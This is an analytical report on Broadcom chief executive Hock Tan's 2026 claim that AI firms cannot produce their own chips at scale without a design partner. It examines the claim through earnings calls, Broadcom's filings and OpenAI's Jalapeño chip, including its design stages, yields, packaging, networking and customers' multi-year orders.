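# Hock Tan's claim that AI firms cannot build their own chips at scale

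## What did Hock Tan say about AI firms making their own chips?

Several companies that develop large AI models now design their own specialised processors to run them, so that they don't depend entirely on Nvidia, the largest supplier. On 4 March 2026, Hock Tan, chief executive of the American chip company Broadcom, told investors that AI developers who try this without a partner like Broadcom face "tremendous challenges". He added that Broadcom would see no competition from such attempts "for many years to come".

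Broadcom designs chips and sells software for corporate computer systems. It had about 33,000 employees at the end of its 2025 financial year, 57% of them in research and development, according to its annual report, *Form 10-K*. The company traces its origins to Bell Labs, Lucent and Hewlett-Packard, and it grew by buying other firms, including the software company VMware. Tan has run Broadcom since March 2006. Before that he headed Integrated Circuit Systems, a maker of timing chips, and earlier he held posts at Commodore, PepsiCo and General Motors.

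### Three ways to obtain an AI chip

An AI firm can buy GPUs, general-purpose AI processors that Nvidia and a few others sell to many customers. It can also commission a processor for its own workloads, which Broadcom calls an XPU. Google's TPU is the oldest large example. Tan says a custom chip can do in hardware what a GPU has to do in software, and so run the firm's models faster or more cheaply.

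A firm that wants an XPU usually hires a design partner to turn its plan into a product that a factory can make. SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom's AI chip business jumps 106%* (2026) reports that Broadcom contributes technology and intellectual property, and that the finished design then goes to a manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan. Broadcom's contribution includes circuits that move data on and off the chip at very high speed (SerDes), technology for attaching stacks of fast memory (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM), and advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit.

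Tan's remarks were about the remaining arrangement, customer-owned tooling. "Tooling" refers to the masks, the patterned plates a factory uses to print circuits onto silicon. Under this arrangement, the AI firm completes the design and deals with the factory itself, without a design partner.

| | Buying GPUs | Designing an XPU with a partner | Customer-owned tooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the chip should do well? | The seller, for many buyers | The AI firm, with advice from the partner | The AI firm |
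| Who turns the plan into a manufacturable design? | The seller | Largely the design partner | The AI firm |
| Who deals with the factory? | The seller | Usually the design partner | The AI firm |
| Who makes the silicon? | Usually a foundry | A foundry | A foundry |

A foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The most important one here is TSMC. Broadcom depends on it too, because Broadcom outsources most of its silicon manufacturing. The dispute is about the work between planning a chip and having a steady supply of finished ones. Nobody in it is proposing that an AI firm build a chip factory.

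The phrase "their own chips" is ambiguous because Tan also uses it for chips that Broadcom helps to develop. On Broadcom's December 2025 results call, he told analysts that two of his customers "prefer to control their own destiny" by creating their own custom accelerators, according to AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Both companies were working with Broadcom. As Tan uses the phrase, an AI firm can have its own chip and still have a design partner, and he encourages firms to do this.

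Arrangements can also fall between the second and third columns of the table. A customer can take over part of a design, or bring one generation of chips in-house while a partner handles the next. When analysts ask Tan about customer-owned tooling, they often mean this gradual shift as well as a complete break from the partner, and his answers do not always distinguish the two.

### The exchange of 4 March 2026

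Harlan Sur, an analyst at JPMorgan, raised the subject on the March call and made much of the case for Broadcom in his question. He said that few attempts at customer-owned tooling had ever succeeded, that the current ones offered at most half the performance, and that Broadcom was 12 to 18 months ahead.

These premises are Sur's, and they need checking against the record of chips that firms have produced without Broadcom. They also do not lead directly to Tan's conclusion. A lead of 12 to 18 months is roughly one generation of AI chips. If a customer's engineers work at the same pace as Broadcom's, the customer's chips will always be about a generation behind, and whether anybody would want them depends on what they cost. A lead of a year and a half implies "many years" without competition only if customers will not accept an older chip or the gap will not close.

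Tan broadly agreed with the premise of the question and began with the difficulty of the technology. According to Techzine, a Dutch technology site, he said a company has to attract specialised designers, organise manufacturing, master packaging and connect the chips efficiently in very large systems. Any chipmaker faces these obstacles, but an established one has already paid for the skills and spreads the cost over many products, while an AI firm has to assemble them for one.

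He then argued that a chip that is merely "good enough" loses, because the AI firm is competing with rival labs and its chip is competing with Nvidia's. When power is scarce, a lab whose chip does half as much per unit of electricity as its rivals' GPUs will train smaller models or serve fewer users than they do. And since Nvidia keeps releasing faster products, a design that would have matched the market when the project began may fall short by the time it ships.

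This is an argument about incentives, since it gives a lab a reason not to attempt customer-owned tooling, or to abandon it, even if its engineers could finish a working chip. It is weaker than it looks because it is based on performance alone and leaves out price. A buyer might accept a somewhat slower chip if dropping the partner's profit margin made it cheap enough.

In his answer, Tan addressed AI firms' ability to make their own chips most directly when he talked about volume. According to Techzine, he said it was relatively easy to design a chip that works in a laboratory, but hard to produce hundreds of thousands of them at an acceptable cost and with sufficient yield (the share of manufactured chips that work). He thus conceded that an AI firm could make a working sample, a point that much of the later coverage left out.

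Finally, he predicted that competition from customer-owned tooling "will come eventually", though not for many years. He didn't say how many, so he could have meant the next three generations of chips or the next ten.

### What the headlines made of it

The version of the claim that spread came from The Register, a British technology news site. Ground News' *Broadcom says AI companies can't make their own silicon* reproduces its headline, "Broadcom says AI companies can't make their own silicon any time soon". The opening lines below the headline presented Broadcom's coming deployments at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as the company's evidence that AI companies and hyperscalers, the operators of the largest data centres, could not "successfully develop and deploy" their own chips.

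"Any time soon" is a fair rendering of Tan's forecast, but the sentence omits that his whole answer was about firms working without a design partner. Without that condition, it seems to rule out work that Broadcom's business depends on, since Meta and OpenAI commission chips for their own use and Broadcom develops those chips with them.

Some reports made the claim stronger than Tan had. The headline on Ground News's page dropped "any time soon". Techzine, which drew on The Register, kept a time limit and wrote that AI firms cannot develop and produce their own chips "at scale for now". The news aggregator daily.dev reported Tan as arguing that these companies "cannot successfully design and deploy their own silicon for many years", although he had called design relatively easy. Another outlet, in a summary on the same Ground News page, came closer to his point by joking that he was warning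 his customers not even to think about designing their chips without him.

Broadcom's customers take part in designing their own chips. In its annual report, the company says it offers technology "for customers to design and develop" chips for their particular applications, and that it builds the products to each customer's specifications. Tan did not contradict this in his March answer, in which he denied that AI firms could soon do without a partner.

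Orders are also limited evidence for Tan's claim. A large order shows that a customer wants Broadcom's chips now and expects to want them when they are delivered, but it doesn't show that the customer has tried and failed to do without Broadcom, or that it has stopped trying.

### What he said before and after

Three months before the exchange with Sur, Tan had taken a harder line. On the call of 11 December 2025 Vivek Arya of Bank of America mentioned an "emerging debate about customer-owned tooling" and asked how Broadcom's share of the work at its largest customers would change over the next one or two years. Tan advised him not to treat what he heard as gospel. He called the idea "an overblown hypothesis" and said that he did not think it would happen. (AlphaStreet's transcript runs this answer on under Arya's name, but Constellation Research's *Broadcom CEO comments highlight build vs.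 buy AI debate* quotes its opening lines as Tan's.)

In December, Tan argued that silicon technology keeps changing, and that a company developing language models has to decide where to put its resources while GPU makers are "not slowing down". On this view, a lab that hires several hundred chip engineers diverts money and attention from its models to redo work that a supplier already does well. He granted that there were "very good reasons" to want a custom chip, but he doubted that all the firms would end up doing the whole job themselves.

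In December, Arya asked about one or two years, and Tan replied with a general rejection that had no time limit. By March he was saying, in much the same confident tone, that the competition would arrive eventually. A single firm that succeeded in 2032 would refute the December statement but not the March one. The March statement is fairer to test because it is later and more carefully worded.

Tan returned to the subject on 2 September 2026, this time in his prepared remarks, when he explained why Google would stay with Broadcom. StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript in English and Chinese, records that he listed Broadcom's SerDes, chip-to-chip links, memory integration and packaging. Above all, he said, Broadcom had consistently taken TPUs from definition to production faster than anyone else and without respins, which are new versions of a chip manufactured to fix a fault.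 He called these advantages "very deep moats for any competitor to cross".

"Any competitor" includes a customer that wants to bring the work in-house, but the competitor Tan named was MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company that is also a design partner for Google. Tan said Broadcom was already shipping its version of the eighth-generation TPU, ahead of MediaTek's version, which had started earlier. The two chips are different products, but if the comparison is fair, it shows that an experienced chip company can take longer than Broadcom over this kind of job. That lends some support to his view of the difficulty, because if MediaTek struggles, a newcomer might well struggle more. But Google's decision to give MediaTek part of its TPU programme is also evidence that a customer can reduce its dependence on Broadcom without taking on customer-owned tooling.

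In September he argued from cost as well as speed. He said that a chip an AI firm develops jointly with Broadcom for its own models would outperform any GPU at half the cost or less. That is a sales argument against Nvidia, but it also brings back cost, which the "good enough" argument in March had left out. If customers would switch from GPUs to XPUs to save money, they could in principle switch from XPUs to chips they complete themselves for the same reason, even if those chips were slightly inferior.

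Tan also told Arya that he expects Anthropic and OpenAI, his newest customers, to become hyperscalers, with chips suited to their needs and data centres that they run themselves. He said Broadcom had set out to help them do this. Although these companies want this much control over their equipment, Tan evidently does not expect them to want control over the last steps of chip design as well, at least not soon. The September call is his most recent on Broadcom's results, and the next is due on 9 December 2026.

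### What Broadcom stands to gain, and what it tells investors

Tan sells the service that he describes as indispensable, and AI chips have quickly become a larger share of Broadcom's revenue. They brought in $20 billion of its $64 billion in revenue in the 2025 financial year, a little under a third, and $16.7 billion of $29.6 billion in the quarter that he reported in September 2026. XPUs, which Broadcom sold to six customers, made up 73% of that quarter's AI revenue, or about $12 billion. That was two-fifths of Broadcom's total revenue for the quarter.

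The growth that Broadcom has promised its shareholders depends on the same few firms. On the March call, Tan forecast more than $100 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2027, which CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success* listed first among his boldest comments. Investors would find that forecast hard to believe if they thought Broadcom's largest customers were about to leave. Some analysts had suggested that Meta's chip programme, MTIA, had stalled. SiliconANGLE reported that Tan dismissed this on the same call, saying the programme was "alive and well". His reply to Sur offered similar reassurance.

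Broadcom has had another financial reason to keep its customers since June 2026, when it set up a financing scheme with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to pay for computing equipment at Anthropic and OpenAI. Broadcom may guarantee part of that equipment's future value. An analyst on the September call put its maximum exposure on the first instalment at about $29 billion. Amie Thuener, the chief financial officer, confirmed that the figure still stood and described the guarantees as low-risk. However, if a customer moved to chips made without Broadcom, the older equipment could lose value just as Broadcom was losing that customer's orders.

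For these reasons, Tan's word cannot settle the question, particularly when he is forecasting what his own customers will do. He may still be right, since he sees their plans years ahead and knows better than most outsiders how often such projects slip.

Broadcom's annual report is a useful comparison because the company is legally required to describe the risks to its business there. The report lists the company's officers as of 18 December 2025, a week after Tan called customer-owned tooling overblown. Broadcom expects competition to increase as "new companies, including some of our customers, enter the markets". It names the "internal resources" of large equipment manufacturers among its semiconductor competitors. It also warns that its five largest end customers account for about 40% of revenue, and that losing any one of them could materially harm its business.

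These passages are limited evidence of what Broadcom expects from AI firms. Broadcom also sells chips for phones, broadband and storage, and the sentence about customers entering its markets covers all of them. The manufacturers with internal resources may not be AI firms, since elsewhere in the report Broadcom lists hyperscalers and AI developers separately from equipment manufacturers. The plainest warning, that customers might "develop these products themselves", is in a discussion of tariffs and trade tensions. When Broadcom writes specifically about its AI customers, it warns that they could run short of money and cancel or delay orders.

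Broadcom disclosed that a single customer supplied 32% of its revenue in the 2025 financial year, up from 28% and 21% in the two years before. PolicyRisk, a site that extracts risks from company filings, quotes the disclosure and describes this as extreme dependence. Broadcom does not name the customer, which may be a distributor rather than an AI firm, since nearly half of Broadcom's sales go through distributors that resell its chips. The 40% figure for the five largest end customers is the safer measure.

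Risk disclosures also list remote possibilities alongside likely ones, and Broadcom gives no probability or date for any of these risks. The annual report is therefore consistent with Tan's statement in March that customers will compete with Broadcom at some point, but harder to reconcile with his statement in December that they would not compete at all.

### Three statements to test

Tan's answer and the headlines about it run together three claims that call for different evidence:

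1. AI firms cannot design competitive chips.
2. AI firms cannot produce such chips in volume without a design partner.
3. AI firms will not replace Broadcom for many years.

The claim about design comes from the headlines, and Tan's own words count against it. It still needs testing, because a firm that contributed little to its "own" chip would be far from able to finish one alone. The relevant evidence is how the customer and partner divide the engineering work, and how the resulting chips perform against GPUs from the same period.

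Tan's central claim in March was about volume. Read as a flat statement of what is possible, it would be refuted by a single AI firm that completed a competitive chip itself, dealt directly with a foundry and deployed hundreds of thousands of units. A laboratory sample or a chip for some minor task would not count, nor would a move from Broadcom to MediaTek, since the firm would still have a design partner.

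That same move would matter a great deal to the claim about Broadcom's position. Customers can replace Broadcom by doing the work themselves or by hiring one of its rivals, and Tan's forecast about customer-owned tooling covers only the first. They can also replace it gradually, giving it a smaller part of each new chip generation, while its revenue keeps rising because the market is growing faster than its share is shrinking. Nine months of events cannot confirm a forecast about "many years", but they can show whether any customer has started to leave, how far along it is, and which route it has taken.

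## What does it take to design an AI chip and produce it in volume?

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first AI processor, is a good chip to follow from plan to volume production because OpenAI hired a new team for it, developed it with Broadcom and has published many of the dates. It is an inference chip, so it runs trained models for users but does not train new ones.

OpenAI (2026) announced that Jalapeño had gone from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the foundry, in nine months, but the whole project takes much longer. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of design work to mid-2024 and counts about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out in November 2025. OpenAI plans to start using the chip by the end of 2026, and most production is scheduled for late 2027. On that schedule, the project will take about two and a half years to reach first use and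 more than three to reach volume.

| Stage | Work | Time | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload and architecture | Decide which models the chip must run well; divide it into computing, memory and connection blocks | About 7 months for Jalapeño, including hiring | AI firm |
| Logic design and verification | Write the chip's behaviour as code and test it | 9 months for Jalapeño, together with physical design | AI firm, with blocks from the partner or other suppliers |
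| Physical design | Turn the code into a layout of transistors and wires | Overlaps with logic design | Design partner |
| Tape-out and fabrication | Send the layout, make the masks, process the wafers | 3–4 months | Partner sends it; foundry makes it |
| Packaging with HBM | Join processor and memory in one unit | Usually weeks | Foundry or packaging company |
| First samples | Run the chip, look for faults, measure speed and power | Several months | AI firm and design partner |
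| Respin, if needed | Correct the design and manufacture it again | About 6 months | Design partner and foundry |
| Testing and volume production | Sort good chips from bad, check reliability, raise output | About a year for Jalapeño | Foundry and test companies, with the partner in charge |
| Racks and network | Install the chips with host processors, switches and cables | Alongside production | System manufacturer and network supplier |

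### From the workload to tape-out

The AI firm contributes most at the beginning, because it knows what its models need. A language model first reads the prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, then writes the answer piece by piece, which depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. OpenAI wanted one chip that did both well. Its engineers paired each group of processor cores with its own slice of memory so that most data would travel only a short distance, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

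Engineers then describe in code what the chip does at every tick of its clock. *The EDA Primer*, a guide to chip-design software, estimates that only 20–30% of the logic in most modern chips of this kind is custom (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026). Designers reuse the rest from earlier projects or license it from specialists. A company designing its first chip has no earlier designs to reuse, so it relies more on licences or a partner's library.

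Verification, or checking that the design behaves correctly before manufacture, takes up to 70% of the total effort. Engineers simulate the chip in software and feed it millions of random inputs that follow the rules of its interfaces. For some parts they use mathematical proof, which can cover every possible input. A chip designer who misses a fault in the circuits may have to pay for new masks, whereas a software company can correct a program after release.

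In physical design, specialised software converts the code into logic gates, places them on the silicon and routes the wires between them. Each signal must travel from one storage element to the next within a clock cycle, which lasts a fifth of a billionth of a second at 5 gigahertz. On advanced chips, the wires cause more of the delay than the transistors do. When a path is too slow, engineers rearrange the layout or go back and revise the logic, so the stages overlap.

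At about this point, the design partner takes on the main responsibility. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that OpenAI did the core design of Jalapeño and Broadcom brought specific expertise. OpenAI credits Broadcom with the "silicon implementation" and Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, with boards and racks. Jon Peddie Research describes a similar division of work for Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU. It says Broadcom turns Google's specifications into a manufacturable design, supplies the SerDes, and coordinates fabrication and packaging with TSMC.

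### First samples and respins

After tape-out, the foundry needs three to four months to process the wafers. The first version of a chip, called A0, rarely goes into volume production, according to Wong and colleagues. Engineers use it to find faults and often order a corrected version, called a stepping.

Jalapeño followed this pattern. In August 2026 Shan and colleagues tested A0 samples in OpenAI's laboratory while the foundry was making a B0 version. B0 improves performance per watt by about 25% and lets engineers trace the chip's activity in more detail, so it may be more an upgrade than a repair. Still, OpenAI, a newcomer working with Broadcom, had its first chip revised before volume production. Tan's boast that Broadcom avoids respins was about Google's TPUs, which have matured over many generations.

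In September 2026 Tan said that a respin costs about $30 million and causes a six-month delay. Both figures are plausible. A set of masks for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars, and if fabrication takes three or four of the six months, engineers have only two or three left to diagnose the fault, correct the design, and package and test the new samples. The $30 million adds $300 per chip to an order of 100,000 chips, or $30 per chip to an order of a million. For an AI firm ordering at this scale, the delay matters more than the money.

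Respins are also normal. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Harry Foster, the company's chief verification scientist, earlier told Semiconductor Engineering that the historical figure was around 30% (*First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*). Siemens sells verification software, so it gains when customers worry about faults. It also changed how it recruited participants between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, which makes the longer trend less reliable. The 2026 survey had 320 participants from custom-chip projects, so 5% is only about 16 people.

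Tan's argument depends more on whether newcomers do worse than established chipmakers. Foster thinks they do. In Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, he wrote that the decline in first-silicon success was especially pronounced among firms that used to buy chips and now design them, including hyperscalers. He attributes this to firms releasing products quickly and patching them later, and treating verification as overhead. But he gives no separate success rate for these firms, so the size of their disadvantage is unknown. If nearly every firm needs a respin, a newcomer falls behind only by needing more of them or taking longer over each.

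### Yield, or how many chips work

A simple formula shows why the yield that Tan spoke of is hard to keep high on large processors:

Y = exp(−A·D)

Y is the yield, A is the area of the chip and D is the number of defects per unit of area. If defects fall on the wafer at random, a chip has A·D of them on average, and the formula gives the probability that it has none. Jalapeño's main processor is roughly 8 cm², about the largest area a foundry's equipment can print in one piece.

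With 0.1 defects per cm², an 8 cm² chip has 0.8 defects on average and a yield of about 45%. With 0.2 per cm², the yield falls to about 20%. A standard wafer, 30 cm across, has room for about 64 complete chips of this size. To get 100,000 good chips, the manufacturer would need about 3,480 wafers at the lower defect rate and 7,740 at the higher one.

Real yields are higher, because designers include spare circuits. An AI processor contains many copies of the same core, and a chip with one faulty copy can still be sold if the designer has planned for it. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño has this kind of protection in its cores and memory channels. As an illustration, suppose that repeated blocks cover 80% of the chip and that it can tolerate one defect anywhere in them:

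| Defects per cm² | Yield without spares | Wafers for 100,000 chips | Yield with spares | Wafers for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 3,480 | 74% | 2,120 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 7,740 | 46% | 3,390 |

In this example, the designer's choice of spares saves more wafers at the higher defect rate than the whole order requires at the lower rate. That complicates Tan's point about yield. The defect rate depends mostly on the foundry's process, and TSMC's equipment doesn't produce more dust or scratches for a new customer than for an established one. A newcomer would instead be at a disadvantage if its own design had too few spares or too little margin for slow transistors, or if its tests rejected good chips and passed bad ones. A design partner can help with all of these problems, but so can experienced engineers employed by the AI firm.

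More chips are lost in packaging. Jalapeño combines a processor, a separate chip for its external connections and enough memory to fill about six HBM stacks, or about eight parts in all. If each part had a 99% chance of surviving assembly, about 92% of the finished units would work. The firm would need some 108,000 good processors to get 100,000 working units, and the 8,000 failures would also waste about 50,000 memory stacks. Manufacturers therefore test the parts before joining them and test the finished unit again, partly under heat and electrical stress, to remove chips that would fail early.

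### How large is 100,000 chips?

In March, Tan spoke of hundreds of thousands of chips, but customers now order in gigawatts of electrical power. Comparing the two requires converting his figure, which is at least 100,000 chips, into power.

The power rating of the chip alone would mislead. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives 700 watts, but an installed chip also needs host processors, switches and cooling fans. Shan and colleagues describe a two-rack system with 128 Jalapeños that draws about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate:

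1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.25 kW ≈ 800,000 chips per gigawatt

If the gigawatt also has to cover the building's cooling and electrical losses, and these add 20%, the number falls to about 670,000 chips. The number also depends on the chip. Tan expects each new generation to draw more power, so a gigawatt would run fewer of them.

At 800,000 chips per gigawatt, 100,000 Jalapeños need 125 megawatts. OpenAI's next target for the chip is 100 megawatts, or about 80,000 chips. But MarketBeat reports that Broadcom's June 2026 call included a contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts for OpenAI in 2027, which is about a million chips. Google is already at that level. The Next Web's *Google is building a four-partner chip supply chain to challenge Nvidia* describes Google's Ironwood chip as shipping in the millions.

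Tan's threshold is therefore low compared with his own orders. An AI firm that produced 100,000 chips without a partner would refute the literal version of his claim, but would cover only a tenth of what OpenAI has agreed to install in one year. Supplying all of them would take about 22,000 wafers, even at the 74% yield in the example, plus memory and packaging capacity, which suppliers have to reserve well in advance.

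### The design team

Wong and colleagues support Tan's point that specialised designers are scarce. A third of the American semiconductor workforce is over 55, too few students are choosing electrical engineering, and companies cannot hire verification engineers fast enough. They also estimate that chip complexity grows by about 50% a year while designers' productivity grows by about 20%. At those rates, the work needed to design a leading chip doubles roughly every three years, so design teams would have to keep growing unless AI design tools change the trend.

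Chips made of several pieces of silicon, or dies, take more work to check, because engineers have to check each die and then how all of them behave together. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, spread the 320 billion transistors of its MI455X over 12 logic dies, using two generations of TSMC's manufacturing technology. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* warns that the finished product can fail even when every block passes its own tests, because the fault arises from an interaction that no single team was responsible for.

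AI firms can solve part of this with money. OpenAI hired a team that took a competitive design to tape-out in 16 months, which is strong evidence against the idea that AI firms cannot attract good designers. But OpenAI did not have to hire all the people needed for physical design and production, because Broadcom already employed them.

AI firms can also buy the design tools. Broadcom itself buys design software from a market that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate. SemiAnalysis, which published both analyses of chip design used here, estimates that Broadcom's custom-chip group spends $200–500 million a year on software, licensed designs and emulation hardware. An AI firm with one chip could not spread this spending over several customers, as Broadcom does. But Tan puts Broadcom's revenue at $20–30 billion per gigawatt installed. For a firm that buys a gigawatt a year, even $500 million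 would add no more than 2.5% to that bill, so the cost of tools is a minor obstacle for OpenAI or Meta, though a larger one for small buyers.

### SerDes

Inside a chip, data moves along many wires at moderate speed. The chip's edge has no room for that many wires, so SerDes circuits combine the data into a few very fast streams and unpack it at the other end. Jalapeño has 32 such lanes, which together carry 800 gigabytes per second in each direction. Each lane carries about 200 billion bits per second, or one bit every five trillionths of a second on average.

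At these speeds the copper weakens and smears the signal, and neighbouring wires interfere with it. The receiving circuit has to reconstruct the data from the distorted signal. Designers cannot work this out entirely in simulation, so they need test chips, and they have to adapt the circuit for each new manufacturing process. A company that has shipped many generations of these circuits has measurements from data centres that a newcomer lacks.

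Dividing a processor into several dies increases the number of connections that have to work, because the dies need short, dense links to one another as well as long-distance links out of the package. OpenAI put Jalapeño's external connections on a separate die, made with a slightly different process from the main processor. An AI firm new to chip design could in principle use this kind of split to design the processor itself and buy the connection die, or a proven design for it, from another company.

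Specialists such as Alphawave license SerDes and other ready-made blocks to chip designers. Synopsys sells many standard interfaces, as well as memory controllers, which matter because HBM needs its own circuits on the processor. Buying these blocks would save an AI firm years of development, but the firm would still have to fit them into its chip and prove that they work there. *How Semiconductor IP Companies Offer ASIC-Like Design Services*, published by Synopsys, acknowledges that standard blocks have become less "plug and play". Synopsys offers help with integration to customers who don't want a full design partner. Because Synopsys is selling that help, its page is good evidence that the service exists but weaker evidence that it is enough for a leading AI chip.

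According to Wong and colleagues, a customer can use Broadcom's SerDes only if Broadcom handles the rest of the chip design. If so, part of the obstacle is commercial, because the best circuits may already exist but Broadcom won't supply them to a customer that wants to design its chip without Broadcom's help. How much this hurts the customer depends on the quality of the alternatives, which may fall behind again when speeds rise. TrendForce reports that MediaTek, which has far more experience than any AI lab, is still developing the next step, 400-gigabit-per-second SerDes, and could use it to compete for new designs after 2027.

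### Advanced packaging

A stack of HBM4, the newest generation in use, has about 2,000 data connections, far too many for an ordinary circuit board. The manufacturer mounts it beside the processor on a layer with extremely fine wiring, then puts the assembly on a substrate, a small board that links it to the rest of the system. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". OpenAI and Broadcom had to finish designing the whole assembly, not just the processor, for the November 2025 tape-out.

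More dies make assembly harder for both physical and statistical reasons. Silicon and substrate expand by different amounts when they warm up, so a large package can bend and crack its connections. Stacked dies also trap heat. A fault in one part can ruin all the others, so in the eight-part example, a 98% survival rate per part would leave only 85% of the packages working.

Broadcom has packaging skills, but TSMC does much of the work and also sells packaging directly to other customers. An AI firm without a partner could use TSMC's standard process if TSMC gave it enough capacity. The firm would have to do the thermal and electrical design itself or hire a contractor.

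Intel's packaging is now an alternative to TSMC's. TrendForce reports that MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai, has confirmed that Google's next TPU will use it. But Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* forecasts volume production only in late 2027, and warns that Intel's yields and substrate supply could hold MediaTek back. Tan has also called substrates a bottleneck, and Broadcom will start making its own in Singapore in its 2027 financial year. A newcomer can buy a packaging process but has no comparable way to make up a shortage of parts such as substrates.

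### Networking

A large model does not fit on one chip, so many chips share it and constantly exchange intermediate results. If the network between them is slow, expensive processors sit idle. Jalapeño's network has a fast level that joins the 128 chips in a rack and a slower level that joins 16 racks, or 2,048 chips. The fast level alone needs 6,144 pairs of copper connections in every rack.

Both levels run on Tomahawk 6, Broadcom's largest switch chip in production, which handles 102.4 terabits per second. A switch with more capacity connects more processors directly, so data passes through fewer switches. Tan told investors in June 2025 that Tomahawk 6 could link more than 100,000 accelerators in two layers of switches instead of three, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

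Multi-die processors also put more demand on the network. Doubling the computing power in a package roughly doubles the data it has to exchange, but not the length of the package's edge, where the connections leave. Each lane therefore has to be faster, which raises the SerDes problem again. A single failed package also removes a larger share of the cluster.

Of Tan's four obstacles, this one least requires a design partner. Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip business, said on the September 2026 call that even AI hyperscalers that don't use its XPUs use Tomahawk 6. He also stressed that it works with Ethernet, an open standard that anybody can connect to. An AI firm could therefore complete its own processor and still buy Broadcom's switches. Broadcom would lose the processor business but keep the network business, which made up almost 40% of its AI revenue in the quarter it reported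 in June.

### What comes only with repeated production

Suppliers already sell arrangements that fall between customer-owned tooling and a full design partnership. The Belgian research centre imec, which also helps companies get chips made, offers any combination of the two. Cadence's *Unmatched Expertise in ASIC Design From Concept to Production* describes a service that can start from a specification, finished logic code or a list of gates, and deliver anything from layout files to tested parts. A firm that bought the whole service would still depend on a design partner, but one that bought help with particular tasks, while its own engineers made the decisions and dealt with the foundry, would be close to the arrangement that Tan thinks is many years away.

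Buying outside help is less useful for the judgements that connect the tasks. Someone has to decide when a design has been verified enough to risk a tape-out, how many spare circuits justify the area they take up, and whether a drop in yield comes from the foundry, the package or the test program. Foster argues that established chipmakers have learned from past failures which rare cases make a project fail, and that newcomers lack this knowledge even when they hire excellent people. Engineers who change jobs bring their experience, but not their old employer's records of faults, its test procedures or colleagues who have solved the same problem together.

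This part of Tan's case is persuasive, and it applies to partnerships as well. OpenAI learns a lot about architecture and logic from Jalapeño, but Broadcom's engineers gain most of the experience in physical design and production. OpenAI could develop several generations of chips this way and still be a beginner at the stages it leaves to Broadcom. It would have to take over some of that work to learn it, perhaps first on a less important chip, and accept the extra delays.

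Jalapeño's schedule gives a rough idea of how long this would take. OpenAI needed a little over three years to get from its first hires to the planned volume production, with Broadcom's help throughout. An AI firm that began today without a partner and worked at the same pace would reach volume in about the spring of 2030. One respin would delay that to the autumn. A firm that already has a chip team could save the months OpenAI spent on hiring and planning, and could start the next generation before finishing the current one, as OpenAI has done. It would still have to wait for the foundry each time to find out whether its engineers had got the unfamiliar stages right.

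## What do the multi-year orders show?

Tan's main evidence that AI firms will stay with Broadcom is their purchase plans. Broadcom's largest customers have already shared their plans up to 2028, and Tan takes this as a sign that they don't expect to replace Broadcom. An AI firm that started today without a design partner might reach volume production in 2030.

Large data centres take years to build, so Broadcom's six XPU customers tell it two to four years ahead how much computing capacity they will need. Broadcom then reserves the scarcest parts: wafers from the most advanced production lines, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and substrates. In March 2026 Tan told investors that Broadcom had secured all three through 2028. By his account, customers with an assured supply have a strong reason to stay, because they would have to wait for the same parts anywhere else.

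The shortage appears to be real. According to StatementDog's transcript of the September call, Tan said that demand for 2027 exceeded his forecast and that wafers, substrates, HBM and ordinary server memory could each become the bottleneck at different times. To address the shortage, Broadcom planned capital expenditure of $1.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 1 November, up from $532 million in the quarter before. Besides the substrate plant in Singapore, it is expanding its factories for the lasers used in optical links.

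### What Tan has announced

Tan gave figures for Broadcom's four largest customers on three earnings calls in 2026. The June figures below come from MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and the September figures come from StatementDog.

| | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Growing demand for TPUs, no figure in gigawatts | A "very substantial" commitment in dollars | Tens of billions of dollars of TPUs a year for several years |
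| Anthropic | Over 3 GW in 2027 | Another 5 GW, beginning in 2027 | 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW more in 2028 |
| OpenAI | Over 1 GW in 2027 | 1.3 GW in 2027, as part of 10 GW by 2029 | 1.3 GW in 2027 and over 5 GW in 2028 |
| Meta | "Multiple gigawatts" in 2027 and beyond | 3 GW through 2028 | 3 GW through 2028 |
| Broadcom's AI chip revenue, 2027 | Over $100 billion | Over $100 billion | About $115 billion |
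| Broadcom's AI chip revenue, 2028 | No figure | Further growth, no figure | $230 billion |

The plans grew less between March and September than the table suggests. OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts is consistent with the earlier "over 1 GW", so Tan may only have made an existing plan more precise. Meta's 3 gigawatts also fits "multiple gigawatts" and did not change between June and September. Only Anthropic's plan for 2027 clearly increased. The forecasts for 2028 are mostly new, and they add far more capacity than the revisions to 2027.

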